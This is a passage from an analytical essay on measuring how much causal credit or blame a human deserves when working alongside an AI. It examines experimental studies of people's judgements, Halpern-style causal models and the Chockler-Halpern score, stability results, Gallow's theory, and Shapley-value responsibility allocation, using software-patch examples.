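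The same idea applies to the patches. The human's score and criticality are equal when both parties write a patch, but they differ when either patch is enough and the AI writes none. The human's score is then 1 but the criticality is still 1/2, so their equally weighted average is 3/4. If people judge repairs as they judge dot games, they won't give the human full credit just because the AI held back. No choice of variables brings the score itself below 1 here, because the human's patch is pivotal.

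### Order, knowledge and options

Some findings do favour one set of variables over another. *Attributing Responsibility* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2013) describes a study in which Mandel used a story about a man who is given lethal poison by one person and then killed by someone else by other means. Participants rated the later act as the more important cause. That act gets the higher score only if the model has variables for what actually killed the man. Variables for whose patch went in first are of the same kind, so the ratings are a reason to include them too.

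But order can also affect judgements when it makes no difference to the score. Suppose Jones and Cooper each toss a coin, and each wins $1,000 if the coins match. Jones tosses heads, Cooper then tosses tails, and they win nothing. When Miller and Gunasegaram asked people about this case in 1990, 92% said Jones would blame Cooper more than Cooper would blame Jones. Both tosses are pivotal and score 1. Adding a variable for who went first wouldn't change that, since a different toss by Jones would still have produced a match.

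Judgements of responsibility can also depend on what the person knew. In a 2012 experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, three athletes performed in turn. Each could score up to 10 points, and their team needed 15 to qualify. When the first two scores had already settled the result, participants gave the third athlete less credit or blame, but only if the researchers had told them that later athletes knew the earlier scores. By analogy, people might give more credit to a developer who didn't know that the AI had already fixed the fault than to one who did, although the equations for O are the same in both cases.

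Athletes who performed well also received more credit and less blame than those who performed badly, even when the result was already certain. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that people consider whether a performance would have mattered if things had gone slightly differently.

Other studies concern what a person could have done. Gerstenberg and Lagnado asked 21 people about two goalkeepers who both jumped the wrong way. The first could have saved the shot by jumping the other way, while the second faced a shot too close to the post to save. Fourteen people blamed the first goalkeeper more, and seven blamed both equally. These judgements mostly agree with the score, which is 1 for the first goalkeeper and 0 for the second if the only alternative is to jump the other way.

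Petrocelli and colleagues found in 2011 that the likelihood of the alternative matters too. They multiply the probability that the person would have acted differently by the probability that this would have changed the outcome. In the earlier example, a human could veto a release but never looks at it. If the chance of a veto was 5% and a veto always works, the product is 0.05, whereas the degree of responsibility is 1. The product seems closer to common sense. Using it also means we have to judge how likely a far-fetched option was, rather than whether it belongs in the model.

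### Norms

Knobe and Fraser (2008) tested the effect of norms with a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left. The problem arose only because both took one, so each act scores 1. Participants tended to agree that the professor had caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant had.

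In *Causal superseding*, Kominsky and colleagues (2015) found that a norm can also affect how people judge someone who didn't break it. When an outcome needed two events, people saw one of them as less of a cause if the other was wrong or unlikely. In one story, a player wins if a coin comes up heads and two dice add up to more than a certain number. People gave the coin less credit for the win when the dice had needed a very unlikely roll. This effect disappeared when either event alone was enough.

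Icard and colleagues used a story about a motion detector to test the reversal that their formula predicts. Suzy and Billy arrive at work at the same time and the detector goes off. In one version, their boss has told Billy to stay away. His disobedience made participants see him as more of a cause if the detector needed two people to set it off, but as less of a cause if one person was enough.

These results help us choose between ways of using a default. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's rule, if either of two acts is enough for the outcome and only one of them is typical, neither is a cause. The rule therefore can't explain why people rate the typical act higher than the atypical one, which Icard and colleagues' formula can explain.

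We can't tell from these results which default to use, though. In all three studies, the researchers wrote the norm into the story, as a rule about pens, the odds of a dice roll or an order from the boss, so participants didn't have to work out what was normal. For an AI that now helps with most repairs, we would need to know whether people judge what is normal by what it usually does, what it ought to do or what its makers designed it to do, and we can't learn this from an experiment that gives them the norm.

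### A human and an AI in one chain

Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied humans and AI systems together in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In most of their stories, a man called Henry Brown uses a popular AI system, which hacks hundreds of bank accounts. Participants from the UK and the US rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the losses. They also rated blame, how far each party could foresee the outcome, and how likely the outcome would have been without each party's contribution. The first study had 50 participants, and the other four had about 160 each, divided between versions of the story.

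| Study | What happens | Human's causal rating | AI's causal rating | Developer's causal rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human sets the goal, AI chooses to hack | 42.2 | 80.4 | |
| 2 | Human sets the goal and the means | 82.0 | 62.2 | |
| 2 | Human sets only the goal | 50.9 | 79.5 | |
| 2 | AI sets the goal and the means | 48.0 | 78.1 | |
| 3 | AI tells the human to hack | 84.4 | 56.3 | |
| 3 | AI sets the goal, human chooses to hack | 92.7 | 27.4 | |
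| 4 | As study 2, human sets goal and means, with developer | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| 4 | As study 2, human sets only the goal, with developer | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| 5 | As study 2, human sets goal and means, AI in two parts | 88.7 | 51.8 (language model), 56.7 (tool) | |
| 5 | As study 2, human sets only the goal, AI in two parts | 25.0 | 68.7 (language model), 78.4 (tool) | |

In the simplest model of these stories, the losses happen only if one party makes a request or remark and the other carries out the hack. Each party is therefore pivotal and scores 1 in every row, but the human's rating ranges from 25.0 to 92.7.

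A score that uses only what would have happened otherwise can't reproduce participants' causal ratings, even if they had a different model in mind. They may have thought, for example, that the AI might have hacked the bank for another user, so that Brown's request wasn't necessary. But their ratings don't follow their own estimates of what would have happened otherwise. When Brown ordered the hack in study 2, they put the chance of the losses at 24 out of 100 without him and 22 without the AI. The difference wasn't significant, yet they rated Brown 20 points higher than the AI as a cause. When the story included the developer, they put the chance of the losses without Brown at 59, but his causal rating stayed high, at 85.7.

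In study 3, Carro and Lagnado kept the same causal chain but swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. When the instruction was to hack the bank, participants saw the human as the greater cause in either role. When the instruction was only to make money quickly, they rated whoever did the hacking as the greater cause, but a human hacker got 92.7 and an AI hacker 79.5.

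Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous than a human, who could have refused the order. In every story, participants' average blame ratings also put the parties in the same order as their causal ratings, though the gaps differ. When Brown ordered the hack in study 2, for example, his average rating was 39 points higher than the AI's for blame and 20 points higher for causation. So participants' answers about causes may partly have been moral judgements. The Chockler-Halpern score leaves out intentions, but adjusting the model to fit these ratings would bring them back in through the choice of variables or defaults.

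### An AI in two parts

Study 5 comes closest to testing whether people's judgements depend on how finely the causal model is divided. Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model, which interprets Brown's request and plans the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carries them out. When Brown had set only the goal, his causal rating was 25.0, compared with 50.9 in study 2, where the AI was undivided. When he had also set the means, his rating was 88.7, compared with 82.0 in study 2.

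The score doesn't predict this effect of splitting. The language model and the tool must both succeed, and dividing the AI into steps that must all succeed leaves the human's score unchanged. Participants seem to have understood that both were needed, since they thought the losses unlikely if either was missing. Carro and Lagnado compare the fall to earlier findings that people give each agent less responsibility when several agents overdetermine an outcome, but nothing in this story is redundant. Their other suggestion, that people spread responsibility over more parties, fits better but doesn't explain why Brown kept his high rating when he had ordered the hack.

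The comparison also has problems because the new story did more than increase the number of parts. It added a passage on how AI agents work, and it described the language model directing the tool to hack the accounts. Participants rated three parties instead of two. The story also left out a paragraph from study 2 in which Brown explains that he wanted the money for a political campaign.

In Study 1, where the story lacked this paragraph and the AI was undivided, Brown's causal rating was 42.2. From that baseline, the rating falls by 17 points instead of 26. Judging by the published standard deviations, 17 points is about three standard errors, so some of the effect probably remains, though the two studies used separate groups of people.

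Carro and Lagnado also report that dividing the AI lowered its own causal rating from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the rating of the language model alone. The tool, which did the hacking, was rated 78.4, almost as high as the undivided AI. The average for the two parts is 73.5.

The evidence about the developer is weaker. When Brown had set only the goal, his rating was 50.9 without a developer and 38.1 with one who had skipped security tests. This is what we would expect from Kominsky and colleagues' work, because the developer broke a norm and Brown didn't. But the story with the developer also left out the campaign paragraph, and 38.1 is only 4 points below the 42.2 in study 1, a difference of less than one standard error. When Brown had ordered the hack, adding a developer didn't lower his causal rating.

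### Assistants that help avoid harm

Carro and Lagnado's stories all end badly, but the human-authorship objective is about good outcomes. An earlier paper, *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), covers both. Its 746 participants read stories about a driver with an AI assistant that gives warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was active or inactive, and the car crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100.

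When the driver avoided a crash, the driver's rating was 43 points lower if the assistant was active and the assistant's was 137 points higher, which gave the two roughly equal credit. When the car crashed, the driver's rating was 28 points lower if the assistant was active and the assistant's was 47 points higher. Whether the assistant used a voice or vibration made no difference. If avoiding the crash required the driver to steer or brake, the driver's action was pivotal whether or not the assistant was active, so the degree-of-responsibility score doesn't predict the driver's loss of credit.

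In a second study, with 194 people, Longin and colleagues removed the AI label and told the crash stories about an ordinary warning system. They report that activating this system had no effect, and conclude that people share responsibility with an assistant only if it uses AI. But the driver's rating was 17 points lower when the ordinary system was active (confidence interval about 6 to 29), compared with 28 points lower for the AI assistant (about 17 to 38). The ordinary system's own rating didn't rise, so people did rate the two devices differently, but the devices may have differed only slightly in their effect on the driver's rating.

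The second study also had no stories in which the driver avoided a crash, so we don't know whether a driver would lose as much credit for a good outcome after a warning from an ordinary device as after one from an AI. If not, the driver's credit for the same action would depend on whether someone had called the device an AI.

### From ratings to an objective

People's judgements put some limits on the model. They are a reason to include variables for what actually produced an outcome and to give less weight to a veto that nobody was likely to use. They also count against any rule that always gives a pivotal human full credit.

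Lagnado and colleagues don't expect people's judgements to pick out a single model. They write that people may build different models of the same story and so legitimately disagree about responsibility. They suggest that future experiments ask people for their causal models separately. This would be a better test than fitting a model to the ratings afterwards, because we could calculate each person's score from their own model and compare it with their rating. Even if the scores matched the ratings, we might end up with as many models as participants. Lagnado and colleagues also suspect that people are good at constructing models that favour their own side in a dispute.

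It is also unclear which description of the AI to use. A company could call its repair system one assistant, or a language model with a tool, and both descriptions would be true. If the effect in study 5 carries over to repairs, the developer's rating would depend on which description people had read. Asking more people wouldn't settle which one to use, because the researchers have to choose a description before they ask.

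Finally, a model that predicts people's ratings perfectly could still be the wrong one to use in an objective. Participants rated a human hacker higher than an AI hacker who did the same thing, and gave a driving assistant more credit for avoiding a crash than blame for having one. A psychologist's model should reproduce both patterns, but someone designing an objective has to decide whether the patterns are insights or mistakes, and can't settle that from the ratings.

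The best argument for using ratings anyway is that human authorship may matter because people want to feel that they achieved something themselves. In that case, we should measure how people see their own part. But most of these studies asked people about strangers in short stories, and a developer who has just spent a week on a patch may judge their own part differently. Asking the developer would be simpler, but the answer would come only after the AI had decided whether to write its own patch.

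## Rules for acceptable models and results on stability

If we can't use people's ratings to choose the model, we might be able to use principles of good modelling. A model can be misleading even when its equations are true, and excluding the misleading ones could leave only models that give the human the same score. Halpern and Hitchcock propose several rules for choosing variables, each based on a way badly chosen variables can mislead us about interventions. They don't expect the rules to pick out a single model, and write that "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables."

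### Variables that we can set separately

Halpern and Hitchcock require that the values of different variables in a model not be logically related. Otherwise, a model with one variable for saying "hello" and another for saying it loudly would let us set the first to 0 and the second to 1, which would represent the impossible case of someone saying "hello" loudly without saying "hello". McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, calls this requirement distinctness and extends it to wholes and their parts.

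In the patch example, distinctness excludes a model that has both a variable for whether the AI supplies a patch and nine variables for whether each of its sub-agents does. But it allows a model with only the single variable or only the nine, so the human's score can still be either 1/2 or 1/10.

The rule helps more in the review panel example, where adding a subtotal of the AI votes raised the human's score from 1/6 to 1/2. If the subtotal is the number of AI approvals, it is logically tied to the votes and we have to leave it out. If it is the reading of a counter that might miscount, we can keep it, and the human's score still triples. Adding a counter seems a poor reason for that increase.

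Read strictly, distinctness also excludes AM, the variable for whether the AI's patch goes in while the fault is still there. AM can't be 1 if the AI has no patch. Halpern and Hitchcock deal with a similar problem in the example of the two railway tracks by replacing "the train is on the left track" with "the left track is blocked". We can do the same here. Let L be 1 if the code is locked against the AI's patch, which happens once the human's patch is in:

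L = H

O = H OR (A AND NOT L)

The human's patch still scores 1, since the fault remains if we hold L at 1 and remove the patch. But the AI's late patch now scores 1/3 instead of 0. If we remove the human's patch and open the lock, the repair depends on the AI's patch, and AC2(b) holds because L isn't on the path from the AI's patch to the repair. By symmetry, a human patch that comes too late would also score 1/3. Keeping AM and declaring the impossible setting not allowable would also satisfy the rule, but the late patch would then score 0 again.

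*A theory of structural determination* (2016) argues that the truth of certain counterfactuals isn't enough to make a model correct, since it doesn't guarantee that we can manipulate the model's causal relations independently.

### Values, presuppositions and time

The values of a single variable should be mutually exclusive. Suppose one variable is 1 if the human's patch fixed the fault and 0 if the AI's did. The fault goes away either way, so no change to this variable undoes the repair, and the human's degree of responsibility is 0. Halpern and Hitchcock would reject this model because the human and the AI might both apply their patches, or neither might.

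A variable's values also have to be fine-grained enough to determine the other variables that depend on it. In one of their examples, a homeowner's door is stuck and opens only with a hard push. A yes-or-no variable for a hard push is enough, unless the model also includes an alarm that goes off at any push. The variable then needs three values: no push, a normal push and a hard push. Similarly, a yes-or-no variable for a veto is enough to determine whether a release goes ahead, but not whether an audit log records that the human looked at the release.

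A variable can also presuppose that an earlier event happened. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a man who dies shortly before his 80th birthday. If the outcome variable records whether he died or went on living, it has no value for a world where he was never born, so his birth can't be a cause of his death in that model. By the same reasoning, the programmer who first wrote the faulty software gets no credit for its repair, because without the software there would be no fault to remain or go away. This exclusion is useful because that programmer might otherwise be pivotal for every later repair.

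If the AI waits to see whether the human succeeds, the model for the patches needs one variable for the fault after the human's attempt and another for the fault after the AI's turn. With a single variable for whether the fault is ever repaired, the AI's action would depend on the repair and the repair would depend on the AI's action. Halpern and Hitchcock find the same circularity in a story about a camper who goes camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and who will start a fire if he goes. They avoid it by using separate variables for the forest in May and in June. With two variables for the fault, the human still scores 1 when H = 1.

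### Which possibilities the rules assume

McDonald adds that a variable's values should be exhaustive as well as exclusive, but shows that both requirements depend on which background facts we hold fixed. Suppose two lamps share one piece of wire that can complete only one circuit at a time. Given that wiring, "lamp 1 is on" and "lamp 2 is on" cannot both be true, so they should be values of one variable. If we allow for a second wire, they need separate variables.

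The patches can raise the same problem. If the release system always accepts exactly one patch, "the human's patch is in" and "the AI's patch is in" should be values of one variable, and the human scores 0. If we consider a system that could accept both or neither, they need two variables, and the human can score 1 for going first. People who agree on how the actual system works can still disagree about which variables to use, and therefore about the score.

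Even the truth of an equation can depend on which background facts we hold fixed. In McDonald's example, a pigeon named Alice pecks only at scarlet things and lives beside a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. "If the chip were red, Alice would peck" is true if we hold the factory's range fixed, but false if the chip could have been another shade of red. Similarly, whether "approve" and "ignore" are a supervisor's only options depends on what we hold fixed.

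McDonald concludes that actual causation itself is relative to a range of possibilities. Once we choose the range, what causes what isn't up to us. In everyday life, we may prefer causal claims that hold under common conditions because then we don't have to keep track of unusual ones. That would be a reason not to base a score on an unusual release system, though it doesn't settle how unusual a system must be to be ruled out.

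In some fields, the task determines which variables to use. Halpern mentions an analysis of software errors by Beer and colleagues, in which the variables come from the program specification. Someone could write a similar specification for an AI that scores human contributions. This would make the scores consistent, but they would still depend on which variables the specification's writer chose.

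### Verdicts that change without end

Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest testing a model by adding variables to it. If the verdict stays the same however many we add, we have a strong reason to accept the model. If the verdict keeps changing, a lawyer could fairly object to an opponent's decision to stop at a particular model. In 2010 they described the conditions for stability as an open research question, which Halpern later took up.

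To make the question precise, we need to limit how models can grow. A model M′ is a conservative extension of M if it has the same exogenous variables, contains all of M's endogenous variables, and satisfies the following condition. For every context u, every old variable X, and every setting w of all the other old variables W,

(M, u) ⊨ [W ← w](X = x) if and only if (M′, u) ⊨ [W ← w](X = x)

The new variables may add detail about how an old variable works, but they can't change how it responds to the other old variables. Giving the AI's patch a new way to fix the fault would violate this condition.

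Halpern proves that verdicts about causation can still alternate forever as a model is extended. He starts with two unrelated events and builds an infinite sequence of models, each a conservative extension of the one before. One event is a cause of the other only in every second model.

A simpler construction shows the idea. Take the user from the first section who posts a complaint that nobody reads, and let T be 1 if the complaint exists. T isn't a cause of the repair. Now add a variable X1 for whether the monitoring system detects the fault, which it did. Had monitoring failed, the team would have learned of the fault only from the complaint, so the repair equation becomes

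O = X1 OR T

Under the contingency X1 = 0, the repair depends on the complaint, which is now a cause with a score of 1/2. Next add a variable R1 for whether the complaint alerts anyone:

R1 = T AND NOT X1

O = X1 OR R1

R1's actual value is 0, so AC2(b) lets us reset it to 0 when monitoring fails. The fault then remains despite the complaint, so the complaint's score returns to 0.

We can repeat this with another danger that never arose. Let X2 be 1 if the engineer on duty believes the monitoring report, and suppose the complaint would have convinced a sceptical engineer. Adding X2 returns the score to 1/2 until we also add a variable for whether the complaint convinced anyone. The complaint becomes a cause each time we add a danger, and stops being one each time we add a variable recording that it wasn't needed. All these models give the same results for every intervention that involves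 only their shared variables.

Halpern calls his result "somewhat disconcerting" but doubts that it matters much in practice. A child may first learn that throwing a rock breaks a bottle, and only later that the rock has to hit it. Such discoveries can reasonably change the child's causal judgements. But most variables we haven't noticed probably matter only in very abnormal circumstances, or we would have noticed them sooner.

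### When normality makes verdicts stable

To use this idea in a proof, Halpern adds a normality ordering and makes two assumptions:

- The larger model keeps the smaller one's judgements of normality. If we set some old variables by hand, the resulting world is at least as normal as the actual one in M′ exactly when it is in M.
- The ordering respects the equations for the new variables. If a new variable has a value other than the one its equation gives in the actual context, the world isn't at least as normal as the actual one.

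Under these assumptions, a single event that isn't a cause in M can't become one in M′. A cause may turn into a non-cause when we add variables, but then it can't change back.

The proof turns any witness in the larger model into one for the smaller model. A witness has to be at least as normal as the actual world, so every new variable in it must have the value that its equation gives. We can therefore stop setting the new variables directly without changing the witness. The remaining changes are all to old variables, and because the extension is conservative, they have the same effect in the smaller model. So if the event is a cause in M′, it was already a cause in M. In the example, the complaint can't become a cause because its witness requires the monitoring system to fail.

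The result is slightly weaker for joint causes. As variables are added, a pair of events can go from non-cause to cause and back to non-cause, because a cause must have no unnecessary parts. In Halpern's example, two scanners record a vote, and one scanner's reading is by itself a cause of the candidate's victory, so the pair of readings isn't a cause. Adding a variable stops that reading from being a cause by itself, and the pair then becomes a cause. Adding another variable stops the pair from being a cause too. But even a joint cause can't go from cause to non-cause and back to cause.

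Halpern admits that respecting the equations is a strong assumption. The usual witness for Suzy's throw is a world where neither child throws, although the actual context makes both throw. We accept this witness because not throwing rocks isn't abnormal for children. His assumption allows no such exception for a new variable and treats its actual value as normal.

This can make the effect of a bad starting model permanent. Suppose the human and the AI each write a patch, either patch is enough, and someone begins with a model that has only H and O. The AI's patch is part of the context, so the human scores 0. Adding A is a conservative extension, but the assumption makes A = 0 abnormal, so the human's score stays at 0. Someone who included A from the beginning doesn't have to treat A = 0 as abnormal and can give the human 1/2. The two people now have the same variables and equations but different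 scores, because one of them added A later.

### Why stable verdicts don't give stable scores

Halpern's theorems concern whether something is a cause. A score can change while the answer remains yes.

In the example with nine redundant sub-agents, the human's patch scores 1/10. Adding the switch that controls them all is a conservative extension, and the patch is a cause both before and after, but its score rises to 1/2. This change cannot be found using theorems that only cover whether something is a cause.

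The normality assumptions stop the score from rising. If the switch is a new variable that was actually on, turning it off is abnormal, so the human's score stays at 1/10. Halpern's proof extends to degrees for single events if we count only witnesses that pass the normality test. Converting a witness in the larger model into one for the smaller model only drops variables, so the number of changes, k, can't increase. Adding variables therefore can't raise an event's score, though it can lower it.

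This also stops the human's score from rising from 1/2 to 1 when the model records the merge order. The human's patch went in first, but full credit requires a world where the AI's patch exists and does not go in, which violates the equation for AM. A human who fixes the fault before the AI does therefore scores no higher than one who fixes it at the same time.

Scores can still fall under these assumptions while the event remains a cause. Suppose the software needs a replacement module. The human writes one (H), and there are two stored copies (B and C). The AI runs an installer (A) that will use any module it finds. If the installer hadn't run, the human would have installed the new module by hand. This gives

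O = H OR (A AND (B OR C))

All four variables are 1. Without the installer, the repair depends on the human, so k = 1 and the human scores 1/2. Now add a variable N for the human installing the module by hand:

N = H AND NOT A

O = N OR (A AND (H OR B OR C))

This is a conservative extension. The human didn't install anything by hand, so N is 0. The old contingency, removing the installer, now fails because AC2(b) lets us reset N to 0, and the fault then remains even though the human wrote a module. Removing both stored copies still works, because the installer then needs the human's module. That takes two changes, so the human's score falls from 1/2 to 1/3. N satisfies its equation throughout, and we can treat all worlds where it does so as equally normal. The verdict is therefore stable, but adding a variable for an installation that never happened has lowered the human's score.

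### A theory whose verdicts don't depend on extra variables

Another approach is to change the definition of cause so that the choice of variables matters less. In *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, Gallow (2018) proposes a theory that gives the same verdict on whether one event caused another in any two correct models that contain both events. This requires rules for which models are correct.

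Gallow starts with a correct model and lets us remove variables that aren't essential. We can remove an exogenous variable, meaning one that nothing else in the model determines (such as H or A here), by replacing it with its actual value. We can also remove an endogenous variable that has one parent and at most one child, if the parent doesn't affect the child directly. In both cases, every remaining equation must still be able to produce each value of its variable.

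This excludes some of the problematic models discussed so far. If either patch alone is enough and both go in together, replacing A with 1 turns the repair equation into O = H OR 1. O can then never be 0, so we can't treat the AI's patch as background. The same is true of an automatic rollback that would have worked. Every backup that was ready and sufficient has to appear in the model, which rules out the score of 0 for the human. If the repair needs both patches, replacing A with 1 leaves O = H, so we may treat the AI's patch as background.

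Gallow's rules also show how badly the Halpern-Pearl definition does by this standard. Suppose the human's patch goes in first, and write the merge model with AM depending directly on H:

HM = H

AM = A AND NOT H

O = HM OR AM

The human's patch scores 1 because we can hold AM at 0. But A isn't essential here. If we replace it with 1, AM equals NOT H, and AM itself becomes removable. We are left with

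HM = H

O = (NOT H) OR HM

Removing the human's patch now sets NOT H to 1, so the fault goes away whatever value we give HM. So the patch isn't a cause, and its score falls from 1 to 0 between two models that Gallow counts as correct.

Gallow avoids this by testing dependence one link at a time. In the smaller model, O depends on HM if we hold H at its actual value of 1, and HM depends on H. This chain makes the human's patch a cause in both models. But a chain of dependence isn't always enough for causation. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, jumps aside and survives. His survival depends on the jump and the jump depends on the boulder, but the boulder didn't cause him to survive. Gallow therefore requires, among other things, that the events at both ends of such a chain be deviant, meaning they depart from a default or inertial state. Surviving is a default, so the boulder isn't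 a cause of his survival.

To get a verdict that doesn't change when variables are added, we therefore have to decide first which values are default and which are deviant, a distinction Gallow leaves to be fully defined elsewhere. The verdict in the patch example depends on this choice. If software normally works, the absence of a fault is a default. The human's patch then isn't a cause of the repair when the AI's was ready to replace it, because the chain ends in a default and the repair doesn't depend on the human overall. Gallow notes in a similar case that once a threat is under way, the bad outcome may be the inertial one. On that view, an existing fault will persist unless someone acts, so its removal is deviant and the human's patch is a cause.

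In *A model-invariant theory of causation*, Gallow (2021) suggests understanding a cause as something that transmits deviant behaviour to its effect. In *How to trace a causal process*, Gallow (2023) still holds that a theory of causation needs some distinction between deviant and non-deviant behaviour. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther call Gallow's theory the strongest competitor to their own, but argue that theirs fits our causal judgements better.

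Gallow's theory also gives only a yes-or-no verdict on whether something is a cause, so it can't measure how much credit the human deserves. Its verdicts are guaranteed to stay the same only when inessential variables are removed. We still have to decide whether to describe the AI as one system or nine, and whether a supervisor could have vetoed a release.

Gallow mentions two ways to decide whether something is a cause without choosing among the correct models. One is to call it a cause if it is one in at least one correct model, and the other is to call it a cause only if it is one in all of them. The equivalent for scores would be to take the highest or the lowest score across the correct models. For the human's patch that went in first, the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0, so its score depends entirely on which rule is used.

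### Simplifying a model exactly

The remaining proposal concerns when a coarse model faithfully summarises a detailed one. In 2017, Rubenstein and colleagues gave a precise test, which requires a map from states of the detailed model to states of the coarse one, and a matching map for interventions. We should get the same result whether we intervene in the detailed model and then translate, or translate first and then intervene in the coarse model. In 2019, Beckers and Halpern refined the test and described a simple case, where each coarse variable summarises its own group of detailed variables and some detailed variables may be left out.

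Suppose the AI has two sub-agents, each of which writes a working patch:

O = H OR A1 OR A2

Let the coarse variable A be 1 if either sub-agent supplies a patch, so that O = H OR A. Setting A to 0 corresponds to setting both A1 and A2 to 0, and setting A to 1 corresponds to any of the other three combinations. The two models give the same repair outcome for all eight combinations of H, A1 and A2. This is an exact abstraction, yet the human scores 1/3 in the detailed model and 1/2 in the coarse one. The scores differ because the score depends on the number of changes, and changing A from 1 to 0 is one change in the coarse model but two in the detailed model.

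Exact abstraction doesn't preserve verdicts either. Dropping HM and AM from the merge model is also an exact abstraction, but it turns the AI's late patch into a cause.

The test excludes some strange models. When we grouped ten AI reviewers into blocs that each voted as one, the human's score jumped between 0 and 1/2. These blocs aren't exact abstractions of ten separate votes, because a bloc variable has no value for the case where its members disagree. We can fix this by letting each bloc variable record how many of its members approve. As before, all eleven reviewers approve and a release needs six approvals.

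| How we group the ten AI votes | Human's score if each bloc votes as one | Human's score if each bloc records its number of approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate votes | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Five blocs of two | 0 | 1/4 |
| Two blocs of five | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One bloc of ten | 0 | 1/2 |

For the human's vote to be decisive, AI approvals have to fall from ten to five. With blocs of two, this takes three changes, because two blocs have to go from 2 to 0 and one from 2 to 1. With larger blocs, it takes only one. None of the scores is 0 any more and the human's score no longer alternates between rising and falling, but it still ranges from 1/6 to 1/2.

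We could accept only abstractions where each change in the coarse model requires the same number of changes in the detailed one. We could then merge steps that all have to succeed, since undoing any one undoes the whole, but not redundant sub-agents. However, the rule would only tie each coarse model to some detailed model. If a sub-agent itself runs three redundant processes, we would again have to decide whether to count it as one part or three.

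## Whether other responsibility measures avoid the dependence

The Chockler-Halpern score changes with how finely the model is divided because it counts variables. Among measures that don't count variables, some divide a fixed amount of responsibility among the players in a game, and others calculate how much an action raised the probability of the outcome. We can compute these measures for the two patches, then split the AI into parts or give someone a new option and check whether the human's score changes.

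### Sharing out a fixed total

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the proceeds of a game in which players achieve something together. It needs a function g that gives the worth of every possible group of players. If the players join a group one at a time, each gets the amount by which g rises when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible joining orders. If the empty group is worth 0 and the full group 1, the values add up to 1.

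Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, use this rule to measure responsibility. In one version, g is 1 for a group whose members could have avoided the outcome by acting differently while everyone else behaved as before, and 0 for any other group. When either patch is enough and the human and the AI each write one, the fault would have stayed in place only if neither had written a patch. Whoever joins the group second therefore raises g from 0 to 1, so each gets 1/2.

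As we saw earlier, splitting the AI into nine redundant sub-agents lowers the human's share to 1/10. The AI's parts get 9/10 together.

If the nine parts are instead steps that must all succeed, the equation is O = H OR (A1 AND … AND A9). The fault stays if the human and any one step fail. The human raises g to 1 whenever at least one step has joined earlier, as it has in nine-tenths of the orders, so the human gets 9/10 and each step gets 1/90. The Chockler-Halpern score stays at 1/2 for this kind of split, so here the Shapley value depends more than that score does on how finely the model is divided.

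Because the total is fixed, the shares also don't show whether there was a spare patch. If the repair needs both patches, either party alone could have prevented the repair, so whoever joins first gets the credit and each share is again 1/2. The Chockler-Halpern score differs between the two cases.

The same dilution occurs in elections. In a 7–4 win, each of the winner's supporters has a Chockler-Halpern score of 1/2. Baier and colleagues give each supporter 1/4, but this must be a slip, since seven supporters who equally share a total of 1 get 1/7 each.

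### Responsibility from a game tree

Baier and colleagues' full model is a game tree. Every branching point belongs to a player or to chance, every branch is an action, and every endpoint has a label for whether the outcome occurred. Some branching points form an information set, which means that the player can't tell them apart and has to act the same way at all of them. Three kinds of responsibility follow, each assigned to the smallest groups that meet its condition:

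- Forward responsibility: the group could have guaranteed from the start that the outcome wouldn't occur.
- Strategic backward responsibility: at some point in the actual course of play, the group could have guaranteed this with the knowledge it had.
- Causal backward responsibility: the group could have avoided the outcome given what everyone else was going to do, even if it didn't know what that was.

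The shares above are for causal responsibility. Strategic responsibility can give quite different shares. Suppose the human writes no patch and the AI then writes one. If the AI could see that the human had written nothing, it could have guaranteed that the fault would stay, so it gets 1 and the human gets 0. If the AI couldn't see this, it couldn't have guaranteed this outcome alone, because the human might already have written a patch. Only the two together could have kept the fault in place, so each gets half the credit for the repair, even though the human did nothing.

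The causal kind depends on strategies, which include what a player would have done at points the game never reached. Suppose the AI waits and the human succeeds. The human gets 1/2 if the AI would have written a patch after a human failure, and 1 if it would never have written one. Which number is right is a question of fact, but the merge log looks the same in both cases, so we would have to inspect or test the AI to find out.

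Baier and colleagues also remove the merge variables. They object to explaining Suzy's responsibility by a world where Billy's rock misses, because nobody decides that it misses. They hold the two children equally responsible, and they would say the same of two assassins who shoot independently, even if physics determines whose bullet arrives first. On this view, a patch applied a minute too late gets as much credit as the one that fixed the fault.

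But someone has to decide what goes into the tree. Baier and colleagues show how to build one from any causal model. Every endogenous variable becomes a player, the players move in the order we solve the equations, and each player's strategy is that variable's equation. They prove that a group of variables has causal responsibility in such a tree exactly when it is a but-for cause.

This translation preserves the modeller's choices. If we apply it to the model with HM and AM, and treat the repair as the formula HM OR AM, there are four players. Leaving the fault in place requires a change to H or HM and a change to A or AM, so each player gets 1/4. Half the share that went to the human's patch now goes to the variable for its merge. Taken literally, the translation also makes the outcome O a player. In the model with only H, A and O, O could prevent the repair by itself, so it gets 2/3, and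 the human and the AI get 1/6 each.

Baier and colleagues built the translation to prove a theorem, and they want to assign responsibility only to autonomous agents. That restriction excludes merges and outcomes, but it leaves open whether nine sub-agents count as nine players or one. They also warn against comparing the values across different plays or models. An objective like J requires that comparison because it averages a score over many possible courses of events.

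### How much an action raised the probability

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from probabilities. For an action a, an alternative a′ and an outcome φ, they define

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

They then reduce blame if the alternative would have been costly. With c for expected cost and N for a number larger than any of the costs, the blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

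δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

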